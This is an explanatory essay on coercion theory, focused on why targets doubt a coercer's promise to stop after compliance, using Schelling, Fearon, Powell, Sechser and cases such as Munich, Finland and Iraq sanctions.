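# The Coercer's Commitment Problem After a Target Complies

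## A threat carries a promise to stop

Coercion is the use of threats to change what somebody does. When a mugger points a gun at a passer-by and demands her wallet, he is the coercer, the party that threatens harm to get something, and she is the target. If she hands the wallet over, she must think both that he might shoot her for refusing and that he probably won't shoot her once he has it. If she expected him to shoot her either way, she would have no reason to comply and might as well run.

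The coercer's promise that giving way will end the threat is called assurance. Muggers rarely need to state it, and rarely do. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" can deter a man only if he also understands "And if you stop I won't." Schelling reasoned that a threat exists to give somebody a choice, and a gunman who will fire regardless has offered none. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of assurance between states, gives an example of a threat without this assurance. Around the time of the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, a senior official in the Bush administration was asked what Iran should learn from the war and replied, "Take a number." That reply could alarm Iran's leaders, but it gave them no idea what to do about the threat.

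The promise is doubtful because the mugger makes it before he has the wallet and keeps or breaks it afterwards, when his victim has nothing left to offer. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind himself in advance to keep it.

Most muggers have a reason to keep their word, since a shooting makes noise and turns a robbery into a murder. But that reason depends on circumstances, which can change. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of the same book, Pauly relays an argument that a death penalty for robbery might lead thieves to kill more of their victims instead of stealing less. Killing the witness would add nothing to the sentence. A victim who knew that would be less willing to hand over her wallet, even though the mugger's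 threat was the same.

### Making someone act, and keeping someone from acting

Deterrence means threatening someone to keep them from acting, as a sign warning trespassers about a dog does. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means threatening someone to make them act, as the mugger does.

A deterrer can keep its promise more or less by doing nothing. The landowner puts up the sign and waits, and every quiet day confirms that people who stay out are safe. Someone who wants to compel usually has to start something, set a deadline, and then stop if the target gives way. Often sanctions are already in force or bombs are already falling, and the target has only the coercer's word that they will stop. In Schelling's example of an order to retreat a mile, the target has to believe that the coercer will hold fire if it retreats and "won't then try again for a second mile". The only way Schelling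 could see to demonstrate this in advance was a long record of keeping one's word.

Demands to act also tend to be vaguer than demands to refrain. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far. When a demand is vague, the target cannot tell what would satisfy the coercer, and the coercer may not know either. Schelling warned that an energetic campaign of pressure produces surprises and tempts the people running it to change their aims halfway. In a footnote, he gave an example from his own family. The vague threat of his anger would start to work on one of his children until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which meant that good behaviour could no longer prevent his anger.

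The line between deterrence and compellence is blurry. A threat meant to end a blockade or an occupation can look like deterrence, but Schelling noted that it is much like compellence, because the target has to change course and the pressure may have to start before it does. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser collects other reasons why scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. These include wounded national honour and Posen's argument that yielding to a compellent threat, unlike yielding to a deterrent one, invites later predation.

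### The coercer chooses twice

Early theorists of coercion focused mostly on the threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. One of the four possible outcomes is compliance followed by punishment. Yet the techniques Ellsberg described all serve to make the threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. Seeming irrational enough to punish at a loss does not reassure the victim that compliance will prevent punishment.

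Pauly shows the gap with two decision trees. In the conventional one, the coercer decides whether to make a threat, and the target then defies or concedes. If the target defies, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. If the target concedes, the tree ends in peace. Pauly's own tree adds a choice after the concession, when the coercer decides whether to punish or withhold punishment. A sensible target considers that choice before deciding whether to concede. If it expects the coercer to punish it even after it concedes, it has no reason to give way, however much it believes the threat.

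A coercer may punish a target even after it complies. Theorists left this possibility out because punishing has downsides for the coercer, which seems to have no reason to do it once it has what it wanted. Pauly replies that coercers sometimes see a benefit. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even though the crew's release had been secured, because he thought other would-be hostage-takers should see the consequences. Some coercers never meant to bargain. Others are sincere but lose control of allies or factions at home, who carry out the threat anyway.

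Kydd and McManus defend a narrower position in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their model, threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, but assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because power is shifting or because the two sides place too little value on intermediate outcomes. This is a fair warning against finding an assurance problem in every failed ultimatum, but it is compatible with Schelling's point. People notice the promise in a threat only when they have reason to doubt it. For example, nobody notices a library's promise not to fine people who return their books on time, because it is so easy to believe.

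### How much trust is enough

A little arithmetic shows how the threat and the promise work together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it treats the target as someone who compares average losses. Let c be what the concession costs the target, and H the size of the threatened harm. Let p be the chance that the harm comes if the target defies, and q the chance that it comes even if the target complies. Defiance then costs pH on average. Compliance costs c for certain, plus qH on average. Complying pays when

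c + qH < pH, or, rearranged, q < p − c/H.

Suppose the target would lose 30 by conceding and 100 if it were harmed, and the chance of harm after defiance is 0.9. The target should comply only if q, the chance of harm after compliance, is below 0.6. If q is 0.5, the target loses 80 on average by complying and 90 by defying. If q is 0.7, it loses 100 on average by complying, so it does better to defy, even though it believes the threat almost completely.

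With a ceiling of 0.6, a target could think the coercer slightly more likely than not to cheat and still be right to concede. Pauly calls conceding a gamble because targets can never be certain of the coercer's sincerity. The more severe the punishment they face for defiance, the greater the risk of betrayal they will accept. In the formula, tripling the harm to 300 likewise raises the ceiling on q from 0.6 to 0.8.

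The ceiling never rises above p, however. As H grows, c/H shrinks towards zero and the ceiling approaches 0.9. By conceding, the target lowers the probability of harm from p to q. If the harm is just as likely after compliance as after defiance, the target has no reason to give anything up, however terrible the harm. Pauly opens the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, with the fool in *King Lear*, who says what he likes because his masters whip him for telling the truth, for lying, and sometimes for keeping quiet.

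### Three ways to break the promise

So far q has stood for one kind of betrayal, in which the coercer takes the concession and inflicts the harm anyway. Examples are a kidnapper who collects the ransom and kills the hostage, and a government that accepts a disarmament deal but leaves its sanctions in place. Pauly's definition of assurance, a pledge not to punish once the target has met the demands, mainly covers this kind of betrayal.

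A coercer can also withhold the harm but make a renewed demand, meaning a further demand backed by the same threat. This problem is central to the theory in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), where the target considers how likely the coercer is to follow through if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. Repeated demands can ruin the target even if the harm never comes. With the numbers above, a target that expects to pay 30 twice faces a total cost of 60, and the ceiling on q falls to 0.3. If it expects to pay three times, the total is 90, which equals the average cost of defiance, so the target has no reason to start paying even if compliance is guaranteed to prevent the harm.

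The coercer may also do nothing for the moment but keep the means of doing either later, like a blackmailer who hands over the photographs but keeps the negatives. Coercers sometimes have a fair reason for this. Schelling observed that when compliance takes time, as with tribute over many years or an activity the target must not resume, the coercer needs a guarantee, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. The target still stays exposed. In 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme after Washington and London had long tried to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him once he had disarmed. Eight years later, as Pauly records, American and British air power helped to topple him.

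How soon a target expects betrayal also matters. A government under sanctions may fear that the other side will never lift them, or that it will lift them and reimpose them a few years later. Pauly gives the first fear more weight. A government that expects no relief has little incentive to concede, while one that expects a few years of relief may concede to get them.

The prospect of making further demands can keep a threatener from harming a target who pays. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who cannot commit either to punishing a refusal or to holding back after payment. They assumed that the threatener can carry out the threat only once, as with the release of a secret. If carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the target pays nothing, because the threat is not credible. If the threatener would gain from carrying it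 out and the game has a last round, the threatener will act in that round whatever the target has paid, so payment gives no protection. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the target pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If there is no last round, the target can end up making a stream of payments, and the threatener holds back because it expects the next one. A target may therefore be safer paying a blackmailer who plans to return every month than one who is leaving town, but will pay much more in total.

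### Refusals with other causes

Targets also refuse for reasons unrelated to the promise. They may think the threat is a bluff, as in Pauly's example of a mugger without a gun, who cannot credibly threaten to shoot. If p in the earlier example were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the ceiling on q would be below zero, and the target would refuse even a fully trustworthy coercer. The demand may also be too large. A target asked to give up something worth 95, when defiance would lose it 90 on average, does better to refuse, however honest the coercer is. The usual case is a demand that a ruler surrender power.

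Pauly treats the traditional commitment problem as a further, separate cause. In that problem, the concession shifts power or reputation against the target, which tempts the coercer to ask for more. Cebul and colleagues treat power shifts as an especially stark form of the assurance problem. Their approach is more useful for explaining why targets doubt that giving way will end the matter, since a target that expects its concession to weaken it has this doubt.

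Targets' disbelief in threats can hardly explain every failure of coercion. By the counts Pauly cites, US threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, and stronger coercers in general have succeeded in 36 percent of cases. Cebul and colleagues infer that a lack of assurances is part of the reason. The figures alone can't establish this, because powerful states may pick the most stubborn targets. Some of the scholars Cebul and colleagues discuss also argue that a very strong state loses little by carrying out its threats, so the threats reveal little about its determination.

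The cause of a refusal matters because the remedies differ. A coercer that masses troops to prove it isn't bluffing raises p. If the target was worried about q, the troops won't ease that worry and may well deepen it. Yet refusals with different causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, as Iraq shows. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He believed in the punishment but saw no way to end it, which makes this a failure of assurance. The crisis of 2002 and 2003 is harder to classify. Robert Jervis, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, blamed Washington's refusal to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. If Washington wanted only the weapons and failed to convince him of that, the problem was the missing promise. If it wanted him gone whatever he did, he would never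 have accepted the demand, and there was no promise for him to believe.

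## Why giving way invites further demands

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept. When one side backs a demand with force, both would therefore do better to agree beforehand on a division similar to the one a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders sometimes go to war instead. Part of his answer explains why a target may refuse to make a small concession even when it looks much less harmful than a war.

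Fearon imagines two people with $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose the coercer would win a war with probability w, and the war would cost the coercer a and the target b, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer to war any division that gives the coercer more than w − a and less than w + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

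The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize or make up for an uneven split. Fearon thinks they usually can. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.

Disagreement about who would win can still prevent a deal. If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. They can't resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating their chances. Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when the two sides know everything about each other.

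### A concession that changes the odds

The $100 example ends when the two people divide the money, but states remain neighbors, and a bargain can change who would win a later war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) presents a model in which two sides divide a new prize in every period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either side can fight at any time to secure its expected share of all the prizes still to come, though fighting destroys part of their value. The share that each side could secure by fighting may change from one period to the next.

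In a hypothetical dispute, a coercer and a target divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, and both value every period equally. A war would destroy a tenth of every prize from then on. If the target fights now, it can expect 0.5 per period, or 5 in total, and the coercer can expect 0.4, or 4 in total. The coercer instead demands a strip of land that the target needs to defend itself. If the target gives up the land, the coercer would be certain to win any later war and could secure 0.9 per period by fighting. It would therefore accept nothing less from then on, leaving the target with at most 0.1 per period.

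The coercer could try to compensate the target for the strip, but it can hand over at most the first period's entire prize at once. The target would then get 1 now and 0.1 in each of the nine remaining periods, or 1.9 in all. It can expect 5 from war, so it should fight.

Both sides are worse off because the coercer can't bind itself to a split. If it could guarantee the target 0.55 of every prize, the target would get 5.5 instead of 5 and the coercer 4.5 instead of 4. But once the coercer holds the strip, nobody can stop it from taking 0.9 of each prize instead of 0.45, and the target knows this when it chooses.

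Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force increases in one step by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the coercer's amount rises by 4.1, from 4 to 8.1 (nine prizes at 0.9 each), while peace saves only 1. A smaller shift would have left room for a deal. If the target could have counted on four ninths of each later prize, receiving the first prize would have just made up for not going to war.

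The coercer may be neither greedy nor dishonest. Fearon stresses that the two sides can understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to agree, because the distrust comes from what one of them will be able to do. In his account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, so the target may resist even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

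The target also has a commitment problem. It cannot credibly commit to fighting later rather than accepting 0.1, because the coercer knows that a weakened target would prefer 0.1 to a hopeless war. If the target could make that commitment, the coercer would gain no bargaining power from the strip, and the target would have no need to fight over it now.

### The Sudetenland

Land can be both the prize and a source of power. One of Powell's examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Hitler threatened war unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a mainly German-speaking region along its borders. Most of the country's fortifications against Germany stood there, so giving up the region meant giving up its main defences. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to the transfer and left Czechoslovakia to accept it or fight alone. It accepted, and less than six months later, in March 1939, German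 troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost unopposed.

The loss of the forts explains why Hitler could take the rest of Czechoslovakia so easily. It doesn't explain why Czechoslovakia gave way, since the target in the ten-period example fights. Czechoslovakia probably gave way because its allies had abandoned it, which had already ruined its prospects in a war. A target that can expect only 0.15 of each prize from fighting gets 1.5 over ten periods, so it does better by accepting an offer of 1.9.

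The forts also do not explain why Hitler wanted the rest of Czechoslovakia. Powell quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who was ready to believe after Germany annexed Austria that absorbing the Austrians and the Sudeten Germans "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards", though he did not think this certain. People who expected further demands in 1938 could point to the strength Germany would gain or to their doubts about Hitler's aims. Both were reasons to expect further demands, so the outcome cannot show which was better founded.

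### One slice at a time

The loss of the Sudetenland abruptly changed the odds of winning a war, but a coercer can also take a little at a time. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the coercer can demand more land in every round, and the land each side holds determines its chance of winning a war. As long as the odds change smoothly with the land, the two sides never fight. The coercer demands just enough each time to leave the target indifferent between yielding and going to war. The target yields, becomes a little weaker, and faces another demand that it is just willing to accept.

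In the model, a target can foresee a long run of demands and still have no better option than yielding to each one. The common argument that appeasement is foolish because the aggressor will be back therefore does not hold there. If losing a little land greatly reduces the target's odds of winning a war, the target eventually loses nearly everything, but if land affects those odds less, the demands lead to a stable division.

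In the model, war occurs again when a single concession would sharply shift the military odds. Powell's examples are a mountain pass, a ridge or a river that gives its holder a military advantage. If the next slice of territory includes the pass, and both sides care enough about the future, the target fights for it because losing it would weaken the target in every later round. This may seem irrational to an outsider, since the pass covers only a few square kilometres and the target may have given up larger areas of open country without a struggle.

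### The cost of paying repeatedly

A payment of money may leave the odds unchanged, and the coercer may still return. Suppose that each payment costs the target 30 and that after every payment the coercer comes back with probability r. The target pays 30 for certain, another 30 with probability r, a third 30 with probability r², and so on. Its expected bill is

30 + 30r + 30r² + … = 30/(1 − r).

If the probability r that the coercer returns is 0.5, the target can expect to lose a total of 60 by complying. The expected loss rises to 150 at r = 0.8 and 300 at r = 0.9. If the target expects to lose 90 by defying the coercer, as in the earlier example, complying becomes the worse choice once r exceeds two thirds.

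The target can refuse later demands, but this helps less than one might expect. If it gives way once and plans to defy the second demand, it expects to lose 30 + 90r, which also exceeds 90 when r is greater than two thirds.

The ceiling on r changes if the target's loss from defiance changes over time. Suppose the target could use a respite to build defences and cut that loss to 50. It would then lose at most 80 by paying once and refusing the second time, so it should pay even if the coercer is certain to return. Defenders of the Munich settlement make a similar argument about Britain, which used the following year to rearm. But a payment can also finance the coercer's next threat. If each payment increases both the next demand and the loss from defying it by half, the ceiling falls from two thirds to four ninths. The target should then refuse even a coercer that is slightly more likely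 to leave it alone than to return.

### What brings the coercer back

The target has to guess r, and can do so by considering what the coercer would gain by returning. Suppose the coercer thinks the target will pay another 30 with probability s and will otherwise resist, which would cost the coercer 70. Returning is worthwhile if 30s is greater than 70(1 − s), so s has to exceed 0.7. The first payment is evidence about s, because it shows that the target had the money and preferred paying to fighting. Walls, allies and police help the target by making its resistance costlier for the coercer.

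Patience affects the size of a coercer's demands as well as their number. Suppose a coercer can take either 10 a year indefinitely or 60 at once, which would ruin the target. If it values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, the yearly payments are worth 100 to it, and it will keep the target in business. At 80 percent, they are worth only 50, and it will take the 60. A patient coercer is almost certain to return, but it has a reason to ask for amounts the target can survive. Shavell and Spier's blackmailer is patient in this sense, because it holds back in expectation of another payment.

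The target's wealth limits how much it can pay in total. A target with 100 that pays 30 three times has 10 left, which may be too little to justify another demand. If it can make at most three payments, its expected total payment is 30(1 + r + r²), where r is the probability that the coercer returns after each payment. This total is below 90 unless r is 1. But running out of money also creates a last round, which removes the protection that the prospect of further payments gave the victim in Shavell and Spier's model.

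A coercer with many targets has a reason to keep its word. If other targets learn that one payment leads to a second, they will be less willing to make the first, which is a worry for criminals who live on ransoms. Cebul and colleagues apply the same idea to states. If a coercer expects to make demands of other countries, its reputation can reassure the target, since cheating now would lose it future concessions. Its reputation offers little reassurance if it doesn't expect to need anyone's trust again. Publicity can also hurt the target, because rival coercers learn that the target pays.

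*Salami Tactics* (2021) identifies five conditions that make repeated small land grabs attractive to states that seize territory instead of demanding it: retaliation would be costly, nobody is likely to reverse the seizure, the seizure is easy, further gains are available, and the expanding state can ease fears that it will strike again. The last condition gives an expansionist state a reason to promise to stop, whether or not it means to. In September 1938, Hitler publicly declared that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe.

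### Refusing in order to deter the next demand

If giving way shows a coercer that the target will yield, refusing might show the opposite. Sechser (2010) uses this idea in *Goliath's Curse* to model why threats against much weaker states so often fail. In the model, a state that gives way damages its reputation and expects this to invite further demands. A weak state may therefore fight a war it expects to lose, in the hope of discouraging later demands from the same coercer or another.

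A target that fears further demands may still give way. Suppose it would lose 60 by meeting a demand and another 40 through the later demands this would invite. It would then rather defy the coercer and lose 90 than concede and lose 100. A coercer that understood this could cut its demand to 45, reducing the total loss to 85, or offer something in return. In Sechser's model, even targets that care about their reputation will accept if the coercer compensates them enough. Coercion can fail when the coercer underestimates the 40. Sechser argues that strong coercers are more prone to this mistake, and that military power can therefore make their threats less effective.

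Strong coercers may also ask for too much. In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the coercer chooses how much to demand without knowing how much the target will accept. A larger demand gains more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail, and a stronger coercer is tempted to take more risk. A coercer that believes the target is determined asks for less, so threats may succeed more often against determined targets than against those that look weak.

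Sechser uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 in both works. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad against a German attack, and his demands included a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. His negotiators tried to find out how far the Finns would go, at one point gesturing to a map and asking repeatedly whether they would "perhaps give up this island". Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. After more than three months of war, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. By Sechser's account, both sides had overestimated the strength of their positions.

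To study such threats more widely, Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4 percent. Coercers that outspent the target on their armed forces did worse than those that didn't:

| Coercer | Threats | Full compliance |
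|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Military spending no higher than the target's | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

These figures fit Sechser's argument that power can backfire, but he points out that they are simple comparisons, and they don't account for what the coercer demanded. If strong states make larger demands, they will fail more often even if nobody cares about reputation. The data also show that targets pay attention to threats. Half of the threats that came with troop mobilisations or other displays of force succeeded, compared with an eighth of those without.

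The success rate is weak evidence of whether giving way ends the matter. Sechser counts a new demand as a new case if it comes with a new threat of force, as happened repeatedly when Britain and France demanded reparations from Germany after the First World War. A target that gave way to three threats in a row would therefore add three successes to the total, even though repeated demands were what it feared. China appears as a target 24 times, more than any other country, largely because of Japanese demands in the 1930s. The dataset also leaves out cases in which a state took land before telling the owner to accept the loss, which excludes many of the seizures that *Salami Tactics* is about.

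If targets refuse in order to deter future demands, they should care less about their reputation when they don't expect any. Sechser's *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) tested this on more than 200 threats and found that targets gave way more often when something limited the coercer's ability to challenge them again. Cebul and colleagues summarize the study as finding that targets resisted more when the coercer was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power over a distance. Some of these conditions should also make the threat more believable and so encourage targets to give way. That they resisted more suggests that the prospect of further demands strongly influenced their decisions.

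### Whether refusal makes any difference

Cebul and colleagues accept this pattern but explain it differently. On their account, a target expects the coercer to make intolerable demands whether or not it complies. It refuses because conceding would mean giving up something valuable without bringing peace, not because it hopes to deter the coercer.

This explanation assumes less than Sechser's, and the repeated-payment formula already uses it. The target should refuse once r exceeds two thirds, even if refusing does not lower r. But a target that expects more demands may still gain by delaying a fight, as the earlier example of building defences showed. Refusing now makes sense if the target would end up fighting anyway and would be no better placed to do so later, or if what it is asked to give up is worth a great deal to it in the meantime.

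Sechser's explanation also has a weak point. Fighting uses up soldiers and money that the target would need against the next coercer. A country may prove its determination but be left unable to act on it, in which case a rival has little reason to be deterred.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when the coercer is only moderately likely to return. At r = 0.5, the target loses 60 on average by complying and 90 by defying, so a target that thinks only about this coercer should comply. If defiance would also deter other demands worth 40, the net loss from defying falls to 50 and the target should refuse. At r = 0.8, both kinds of target refuse, so their behaviour can't be used to tell them apart. Most of the famous cases involve coercers like Stalin and Hitler, whose neighbours had good reason to expect them to return.

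Finland shows how hard it is to separate the motives. Fearon uses it in one article both as a small country that fights a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate and as an example of the power-shift argument, in which the Finns refuse to give Stalin the islands because they think he would use them to press for more. Cebul and colleagues' explanation also fits. The Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) describes the Soviet invasion as an attempt to install a puppet Communist regime, and if that was Stalin's aim all along, no concession would have satisfied him. The three Baltic states let Soviet troops in during the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year, while Finland stayed independent. Finland's resistance seems to have been rewarded, though it was also harder to conquer, and the outcome doesn't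 show whether the Finns expected a reward.

Better evidence would come from cases in which the two motives lead to different behavior. One would be a demand made in secret. A target that cares about its reputation with other states should be more willing to give way when they can't see it, while a target that simply doesn't believe the coercer's promise should refuse either way. (The coercer would still learn from a secret concession, so this test works only for reputation with others.) Another would be a coercer that can no longer return while the target still has other enemies. In Cebul and colleagues' account, the target could then safely give way, but in Sechser's it might refuse in order to deter the others. Sechser's finding that targets yield more to constrained coercers doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because both predict it when the coercer is the only enemy considered.

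Records of what leaders told each other could also help distinguish the two explanations. Sechser's model fits a minister who argues that a firm answer will discourage the coercer from making more demands, while Cebul and colleagues' account fits one who argues that the coercer will attack next year whatever the answer. Checking whether refusal reduced later demands is a weaker test, since leaders may have refused in the hope of a deterrent effect that never came.

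Unlike historians, experimenters can control what participants believe about the future. Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot prove that disbelief in the coercer's promise causes targets to resist, and Cebul and colleagues ran a survey experiment partly to fill that gap. To test whether people refuse in order to deter later demands, an experiment would have to tell some participants that refusing will make such demands less likely and others that it will make no difference. If both groups refused equally often, the hope of deterring later demands would explain little of their resistance.

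*Coercion and Provocation* describes cases in which threats seem to strengthen a target's will to resist, and offers an explanation based on honour as well as reputation. A government that feels insulted may refuse a demand even if it believes that the coercer would make no more demands after it complied.

The disagreement matters for a coercer that wants only one thing. If the target only doubts the coercer's promise, a convincing guarantee could win the concession. If the target is worried about what other states will conclude, even a perfect guarantee may fail, and the coercer would do better to ask for less, offer something in exchange or let the target give way privately.

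## Why stronger threats make weaker promises

A coercer with more bombers can punish a defiant target at less risk to itself, so the target has more reason to believe the threat. But the coercer could also use those bombers to punish a target that had complied, and the target could do little about it. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma, because the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish a compliant target less believable. A coercer could reassure the target by destroying its own bombers or putting them out of reach, but the target might then doubt the threat. Equally strong states have less of this problem, because each can punish the other for cheating.

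A stronger threat can backfire, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose again that the target loses 30 by conceding and would lose 100 from the threatened harm. The chance of harm is 0.7 if it defies the coercer and 0.3 if it complies. On average, the target loses 60 by complying and 70 by defying, so it complies. The coercer then moves its bombers closer, which raises the chance of harm after defiance to 0.9. If the move also raises the chance of harm after compliance to 0.65, the target loses 95 on average by complying and 90 by defying. It now refuses, although it believes the threat more than it did before. A stronger threat helps the coercer only while the chance of harm after defiance exceeds the chance after compliance by more than 0.3.

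A coercer's preparations can also weaken its control over whether it strikes. By early 2003 the United States had sent tens of thousands of troops to Iraq's borders, partly to frighten Saddam Hussein into complying. The Pentagon then told the White House that the troops could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat, so the deployment had given Washington a reason to attack by spring whatever Saddam did.

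### How harm can follow compliance

Some coercers plan to attack from the start and negotiate as a cover. Japan kept negotiating in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. Troops on a border look much the same whether their government wants a concession or an invasion, so a target has to allow for both.

Even sincere coercers can fail to stop punishing a target that complies, partly because they often back several demands with the same punishment. If a government is under sanctions for both its weapons programme and its treatment of dissidents, giving up the weapons may bring no relief. South Africa's leaders reasoned this way about nuclear concessions in the 1980s, when their country was also under sanctions for apartheid. Pauly proposes attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that the coercer can lift one and keep the others.

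New disputes can undo the separation. In 2023 Iran agreed to free five American detainees, and Washington agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money held in South Korea. Iran freed the detainees and the money went to Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again.

A target may also face several coercers, one of which wants more than the others. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and agreed to let it leave. His Native American allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, felt cheated by terms they had not accepted and attacked the retreating column. Pauly calls such parties spoilers, and a legislature that can impose its own sanctions may be one too. A coercer can buy spoilers off, restrain them or keep them out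 of the talks. Allies with smaller demands can make the coercer's promise more credible, because they may object if it breaks its word.

Finally, a concession may reveal new wrongdoing. A government that admits to a secret weapons programme gives the coercer evidence of guilt, and may anger it into punishing more. The coercer can't rule out further punishment in advance, since it doesn't know what it will learn. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, calls the target's predicament the cheater's dilemma. Pauly recommends that the coercer show the target the evidence it already has, so that a confession reveals little that is new.

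These remedies also help a target judge whether the coercer is sincere. A government looking for an excuse to attack has little reason to put political effort into separating its demands, to exclude its most hawkish allies or to keep damning evidence private. These signals are imperfect, though, because a patient deceiver could do all three.

### An experiment with an imaginary crisis

Cebul and colleagues tested whether power and past behaviour affect belief in threats and promises. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to a fictional US president in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces to push them out of nearby waters if Washington refused,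 and its leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations if Washington agreed.

The researchers randomly varied two details. Respondents read either that China had military superiority in the region or that the United States did. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement dividing other islands with Vietnam or that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Respondents then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if Washington refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if Washington agreed. They also chose a response to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it whatever the consequences. The table gives the average effect of each detail, after adjusting for respondents' party, age, education and other traits.

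| What respondents reported | Effect of a stronger China | Effect of China keeping its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.45 | −0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| Belief in the promise (five-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Greater power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the assurance dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, and respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. In this crisis, the dilemma reduced the benefit of power without cancelling it. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that a coercer whose threats everyone already believes might gain little from more power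 and lose more through distrust, but the experiment did not test this.

A record of restraint made the promise more believable without detectably weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues also estimated how much of each effect passed through respondents' beliefs about the promise. The results fit their theory, but the method assumes that no unmeasured trait influenced both those beliefs and the willingness to resist, and they acknowledge that they can't rule one out.

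All the effects are modest. Even with respondents' personal traits included, the statistical models explain only about a tenth of the variation in willingness to resist. The wording also makes the finding about restraint harder to interpret, because respondents who read that China had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise. They may have been reacting to China's apparent ambitions as much as to its record of keeping agreements.

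Members of the public may also reason differently from the officials who make such decisions. To check, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2020), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, repeated the analysis with the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced willingness to resist by about 50% more than in the full sample. China's power no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to resist, though a modest effect would be hard to detect with so few respondents. Older graduates are still a poor proxy for foreign ministers, and all the respondents were advising a superpower about islands that another country administers, a very different position from that of a weak government under sanctions or facing invasion.

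### Iraq: no way to end the sanctions

Saddam Hussein recorded his meetings, and American forces captured many of the tapes in 2003. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of what a target believed. Pauly uses them to explain why Iraq cooperated less and less with weapons inspectors during the 1990s, even though sanctions were crippling its economy.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council said it would lift sanctions only if Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Saddam had his stocks of forbidden weapons destroyed, mostly in secret, and expected a short inspection. He admitted only what he thought the inspectors already knew, because he feared that admitting more would give Washington a reason to punish him. By August 1991 he was telling his advisers, "I have given them everything", and complaining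 that he had got nothing in return. In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring after resisting it for two years, but the sanctions again stayed in place.

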